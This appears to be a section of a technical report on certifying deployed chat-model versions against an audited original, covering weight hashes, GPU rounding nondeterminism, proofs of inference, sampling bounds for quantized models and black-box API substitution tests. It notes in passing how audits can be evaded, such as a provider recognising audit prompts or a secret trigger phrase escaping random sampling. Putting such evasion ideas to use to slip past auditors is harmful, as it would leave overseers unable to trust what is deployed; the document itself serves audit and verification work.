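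Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other position, with a fixed rule for ties. Equivalence is decidable for these models because each can be translated into a formula of temporal logic, which describes the order of symbols in a sequence. But the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so every algorithm needs exponential memory on some pairs of models.

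The reason is that small transformers of this kind can enforce very long patterns. One such transformer accepts only words that list 16 symbols, each preceded by its four-bit address, with restrictions on which symbols may be neighbours. Ten-bit addresses allow 1,024 symbols, enough for the tape of a machine that counts to 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸. A word that records such a computation must be at least that long, so two transformers may agree on every word anyone could test.

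Softmax attention becomes simpler at finite precision. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) reports that finite-precision softmax transformers in which each position can see only earlier ones correspond to formulas with a single temporal operator.

### Limiting length and precision

The practical remedy is to fix both a maximum length L and a number format. If L is given in unary, any word on which the two models differ is a short proof that they are not equivalent, so equivalence is in coNP, as it is for feedforward ReLU networks. Fixed precision also allows softmax models to be compared exactly, because each output is a definite string of bits.

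The check can still require a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and only 20 positions, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible words. For recurrent ReLU networks in exact arithmetic, the auditor can copy the recurrent layer once for each step and give the resulting feedforward network to a solver. Two networks with 100 units each, unrolled for 50 steps, produce a difference network with 10,000 hidden units, more than any pair in the VeryDiff experiments above.

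Equivalence is impractical to check if the precision is fixed but the input length is unbounded. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that a recurrent network with D units of k bits each is a finite automaton with at most 2^(kD) states, which is 2⁸⁰⁰ for 100 units of 8 bits. Kiefer's length bound also applies to finite automata, so if two such networks differ, they differ on some input of at most 2⁸⁰¹ symbols, but no computer can search that far.

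The certificate covers only words of up to L symbols. Transformers usually have a maximum context length, which an auditor can use as L if the check is feasible at that length. A recurrent model has no built-in limit, so the certificate covers everything it reads only if the deployment software resets it after L symbols.

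## What a safety auditor can certify when equality cannot be checked

Suppose a safety team has audited a chat model, and the developer then ships three versions of it. One runs the same weights with rewritten code, one stores the weights at 4-bit precision, and one was trained for another month on customer conversations. No exact solver can compare whole models of this size. The auditor can still certify something about each version, but must first work out which claims could be true.

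| Deployed version | Strongest claim that can be true | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, rewritten code | equal in exact arithmetic, with differences only from rounding | hash of the weight file and a proof for each code change |
| 4-bit weights | outputs usually close, and safety behaviour rarely changes | guaranteed bounds for small parts, sampling for the whole model |
| Further training | about as safe in the respects measured | new evaluations and a record of the training |

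### Same weights, rewritten code

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the deployed weight file and the audited one have the same hash, the auditor can treat them as identical. This is a stronger condition than computing the same function, so findings about the model's internals also carry over. But any change to the file, even swapping two hidden units or saving the weights in another format, produces an unrelated hash, and the auditor can't tell from it whether the change was harmless. If the developer hashes each weight matrix separately, the auditor can at least see which matrices changed.

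The auditor should also hash everything else that affects the output, including the tokenizer, the sampling settings and the template that surrounds the user's prompt. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, report being misled by the Llama-3.2 template, which inserts the current date. Test runs on either side of midnight therefore gave the model different prompts. This alone raised the share of prompts on which two GPUs disagreed, by up to 37.6 percentage points.

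A matching hash doesn't prove that the server loads that file. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about verifying AI development, describes hardware that can attest which model and code are running. The auditor must trust the chip's manufacturer and how it handles the keys, and the hardware has limited protection against physical attacks. Current versions are typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

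For the rewritten code, the developer can keep a chain of small certified steps. A compiler might merge two linear layers, reorder some units, then replace the attention code with a faster version. Comparing only the first and last versions can be very hard, but each step is easy to certify when the developer makes it, because the developer knows what changed. For each step, the developer logs the file's hash before and after the change, along with the evidence, such as a proof that the rewriting is valid for all weights or a list of where each unit moved. The auditor checks the evidence and confirms that each step starts from the file that the previous one produced. If 40 steps each rely on a random test with an error probability of at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the whole chain has an error probability of at most 8 × 10⁻¹³.

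A single approximate step makes the whole chain approximate. Its tolerance must be stated for the model's final output, because later layers can amplify a change of 0.001 in the output of one block. Statistical bounds add across steps. If two successive steps each change the model's decision to refuse on at most 3 in 100,000 prompts, together they change it on at most 6 in 100,000. If each bound holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence.

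### The same weights on different hardware

Even identical model files can give different outputs, because GPUs round the results of arithmetic. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications with the same inputs on three Nvidia GPUs (A100, L40S and H100), using 32-bit arithmetic and Nvidia's standard library. None of the seven gave identical bits on all three GPUs. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88–99% of the output numbers differed, by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. The library adds numbers in a different order on each GPU, and the GPUs' matrix units round in ways that Nvidia does not document. *TOPLOC* (2025) lists other causes, such as differences in library version or attention code, and splitting a model across several GPUs.

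Rounding errors in BF16, the 16-bit format in which many models run, are about 10,000 times larger, and they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Cooper and colleagues cite measurements across 12 combinations of hardware and settings where accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens.

The audited model may therefore fail an exact equality test against itself. An auditor can measure this harmless disagreement by running the audited model on two machines, and then check whether the rewritten version disagrees with the audited model more often than that. The auditor could also remove the cause. Cooper and colleagues wrote matrix multiplication code that always adds in the same order, and all seven cases then gave identical bits on the three GPUs. Their code covers only the linear layers, so attention and normalization could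 still differ.

A certificate for this version could read:

> The deployed weight file, tokenizer and prompt template have the same SHA-256 hashes as the audited ones. In exact real arithmetic, the deployed code computes the same function as the audited code for all weights and for inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. This certificate does not cover rounding.

### Proving that a reply came from the audited weights

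Customers and outside evaluators usually cannot inspect the server. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two reasons this matters: a routing service could secretly substitute a cheaper model, and an attacker could tamper with the replies. With a proof of inference, the provider publishes a commitment to the weights and attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. If an auditor has confirmed that the commitment matches the audited file, every proven reply comes from the audited model, so nobody has to compare two models on all inputs.

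Most of the work in a neural network consists of adding up products, and the sum-check protocol lets a verifier check a long sum without recomputing it. Take a unit with weights 2, 1, 3, 5 and inputs 4, 6, 1, 2. The prover claims that the weighted sum is 27. All arithmetic is modulo 101. One round goes as follows:

1. The prover draws a line from each number in the first half of a list to its partner in the second half. The weights become 2 + t and 1 + 4t, and the inputs become 4 − 3t and 6 − 4t. Setting t = 0 gives the first half of each list, and t = 1 gives the second.
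2. The prover multiplies the matching lines, adds the results and sends the polynomial g(t) = (2 + t)(4 − 3t) + (1 + 4t)(6 − 4t) = 14 + 18t − 19t².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 14 + 13 = 27.
4. The verifier draws a random t, say 3. The weights are now 5 and 13 and the inputs −5 and −6. The prover must next show that the two remaining products add up to g(3) = −103, which is 99 modulo 101.

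Each round halves the number of products, so a sum of 8,192 products takes 13 rounds. At the end, two numbers remain, one computed from the weights and one from the inputs. The commitment lets the prover reveal the number computed from the weights with evidence that it is correct, so the verifier never needs the full list of weights.

The verifier's random draw of t serves as a polynomial identity test. If the prover falsely claims that the sum is 28, it has to send a polynomial other than g to pass step 3, such as h(t) = 14 + 19t − 19t². The difference h − g is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 2, so a random t is one of its zeros with probability at most 2/101. At t = 3, h gives 1 instead of 99, and the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. *Sable*, a proof system for chat models (Solberg, 2026), draws the random numbers from a field with about 2¹²⁴ elements,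 so thirteen rounds have an error probability of at most about 10⁻³⁶.

Softmax and rounding are not sums of products, so Sable looks up their results in tables of integers. To show that the values a₁, …, a_N all appear in a table, the prover compares

1/(Z − a₁) + … + 1/(Z − a_N)

with the sum of m(v)/(Z − v) over all table entries v, where m(v) is the number of times v was used. The verifier tests this identity at a random Z. As in the random test for polynomial networks, multiples of the prime p can hide an error, because p copies of a wrong value a add p/(Z − a), which is zero modulo p. A text of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, while p is only about 2.1 billion. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups smaller than p.

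### What proofs of inference cost

The next table compares three systems, each running on one GPU, though not the same model. The zkLLM figures are from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), and the FlashProve figures are from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| System | Parameters of the model | Tokens per second | Proof size | Time to check a proof |
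|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2.6 | under 200 kB | not given |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 | 135 MiB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active per token | 110 | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds |

A Sable proof takes 41–50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. FlashProve's overhead per GPU is about 72 times ordinary serving, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default proves only the single token that follows a given text, whereas Sable proves the whole reply, including where it ends.

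An auditor could reduce the computation needed by demanding proofs for only a random 1% of replies, chosen after the provider has sent them and committed to a record of each. If proving a reply takes 50 times as much computation as generating it, this adds about half of the original computation. A provider that substituted another model in 500 replies would have about a 0.7% chance of escaping detection.

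Sable and FlashProve both prove that an integer version of the model produced the output. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same top token as the BF16 original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. An auditor who relies on such proofs should therefore evaluate the integer version itself. Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights. Its designers proved the protocol correct in Lean but, Pogorelec reports, do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly.

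*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the provider's usual floating-point code and proves only a random sample of the computation, each part to within a rounding tolerance. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering the share that can be skipped to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

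Giving up cryptographic guarantees saves much more time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one inference of Llama-2-7B. The paper's own method reveals only some of the intermediate values and takes milliseconds, but it relies on an assumption called separability, which the paper supports with experiments.

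### Quantized weights: how often does behaviour change?

Rounding the weights to 4 bits changes the function, so a certificate of equality would be false. Verifiers can bound the change in small networks. For a whole chat model, the auditor can run both versions on a sample of prompts and count the prompts on which their outputs differ.

An auditor can more usefully count a disagreement when one version refuses a request and the other complies. Requiring identical text is too strict, because the wording can change without any measurable change in safety, as it did in Kaya's 8-bit copies.

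Suppose the auditor finds no disagreement on 100,000 independent prompts. If the true disagreement rate were 3 × 10⁻⁵, this would happen with probability (1 − 0.00003)^100,000, or about 5%, so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁵. In general, N prompts without a disagreement give a bound of about 3/N, however large the model is. The bound rises to 4.7/N with one disagreement and 17/N with ten. In a service with 100 million requests a day, a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ would still mean 3,000 changed decisions daily.

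The bound holds only for the distribution from which the auditor drew the prompts, and only if the draws were independent. If 1,000 users contributed 100 similar prompts each, the sample may give little more information than 1,000 independent prompts, in which case the bound rises to about 0.3%.

Sampling also gives no assurance about rarer inputs or inputs that an attacker chooses. Any realistic random sample would miss a ReLU unit that is active only near one corner of a cube, and a secret trigger phrase can be just as rare. Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, some planted differences are undetectable by any efficient test.

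The auditor should report both how often the versions disagree and whether the harmful rate went up. Suppose that on 10,000 harmful requests, only the original complies in 200 cases and only the 4-bit version complies in another 200. The overall rates are identical, although 4% of the decisions changed. The standard error of the difference in rates is √400/10,000, or 0.2 percentage points, which gives an upper limit of 0.33 points at 95% confidence. A suitable certificate would be:

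> The 4-bit version is not equal to the audited model. The two versions made different decisions on 400 of 10,000 harmful requests, which were drawn at random from a fixed collection after both files were final. With 95% confidence, the 4-bit version's compliance rate on the full collection is at most 0.33 percentage points higher than the audited model's. This certificate does not cover other requests or prompts designed to exploit the difference.

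### Testing an API from outside

An auditor with access only to an API can ask whether the API's replies follow the same probability distribution as those of the stated model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) formulates the problem this way. The provider might serve a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned variant or a different model, perhaps unintentionally.

An auditor can sample many replies to a prompt from a trusted copy of the model, score them along with the API's reply, and note where the API's reply ranks. If the API serves the same model with the same settings, every rank is equally likely, so an uneven spread of ranks over many prompts is evidence of substitution. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) applies such a test to Gemma-2-9b-it and a 4-bit copy of it. The paper also warns against unusual audit prompts, because a dishonest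 provider could recognize them and send only those to the real model.

Honest providers use different temperatures and system prompts, which also change the distribution. *API-TAIL* (2026) first removes the shift that these choices cause across a whole batch of replies, then tests what remains. On 26 honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When another model supplied 10% of the replies, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

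These error rates are too high to justify accusing a provider on the basis of one test. If one endpoint in twenty substituted models, and the test had a false-alarm rate of 6.9% and a detection rate of 69%, only about a third of its alarms would be correct. Repeating the test with new prompts would help. A pass shows only that the test did not detect a substitution, since a provider could change the model's behaviour on a few rare prompts and leave the overall distribution almost unchanged.

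### Reading a random sample of the weights

An auditor can also sample the weights at random. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* studies whether a few weights are enough to tell if a network computes a given simple function. The main example is a ReLU network with inputs of 0 or 1 and no biases, where a positive output means "yes" and any other output means "no". The network is (ε, δ)-far from the function that is always "no" if every way of changing a fraction ε of the weights in each layer leaves the output "yes" on more than a fraction δ of the inputs.

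For one hidden layer, the tester picks a few input units and hidden units at random, reads only the weights connecting them to each other and to the output, and shifts the output threshold slightly. It accepts if this small network outputs "no" on every input. With high probability, it accepts any network that always outputs "no" and rejects any network that is far from doing so. The number of weights it reads depends on ε and the error probability, but not on the size of the network. For some networks that it rejects, finding a "yes" by trying random inputs would take exponentially many tries.

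The result is relevant to equivalence because two networks f and g are equal exactly when ReLU(f − g) + ReLU(g − f) is zero everywhere. But acceptance is weak evidence for a safety auditor, since it doesn't rule out a harmful change to a small share of the weights. Closeness to a function is also easy to satisfy for most purposes. In any network with 10,000 inputs and one hidden layer of at least ten units, changing at most 10% of the weights can make the network agree with either the constant "no" or the OR function on 99.9% of inputs.

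The method is also resource-intensive. For ε = 0.1 and an error probability of 1%, the formula for the number of weights gives about 48 million, before multiplying by a constant factor. The theorem assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which is not true of prompts. If the input distribution is unknown, the number of queries must grow almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

### Further training

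A month of further training is meant to change the function, so the auditor has to evaluate the new model. The old findings help the auditor choose what to test first, but they are not evidence about the new model's behaviour.

A proof of training can establish where the model came from. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the system VeriLoRA proves that each fine-tuning step used the committed data and weights. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, this takes 122–249 seconds per step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would take 34–69 hours on one GPU. Such a proof rules out undisclosed data in the steps it covers, but it doesn't show what the model learned from the disclosed data. The certificate should therefore keep the model's origin separate from its safety:

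> The deployed model differs from the audited model. The developer trained it from the audited weights on the data set with the stated hash. The auditor repeated on the new model the twelve evaluations listed in the appendix and reports their results there. No other finding of the earlier audit carries over.

### Is equality the right target?

Audits arguably should not aim for equality. Two models that give different answers may be equally safe, and an update that teaches a model to refuse more attacks changes the function it computes while making it safer. Proving that a model is equal to a dangerous one does not show that it is safe. The European code of practice accordingly compares models by their safety and does not require equality.

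If two models are equal, every audit finding about one applies to the other without a second audit, including findings about properties that nobody thought to compare. A safety comparison covers only what the auditor measured. An auditor who had compared only quality would have passed the nine quantized models in which Kadadekar found fewer refusals. Equality also means that if a researcher finds a new jailbreak in the audited model a year later, the developer of the equal model knows their model has the same weakness.

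Small losses of safety can add up over several releases, just as tolerances do, so an auditor who compares models on safety should measure each release against the original audited model.

When a network's code has been rewritten, the auditor should ask for a proof that the old and new versions compute the same function in exact arithmetic. Such a proof is often easy to produce and saves repeating the audit. Quantization and further training change the function, so the auditor then has to measure safety directly. How much the auditor must measure depends on the change. After quantization, it may be enough for low-risk uses to compare the two networks on the same inputs, covering the behaviours that matter most. A month of training on new data, however, can create abilities that the first auditor had no reason to test.
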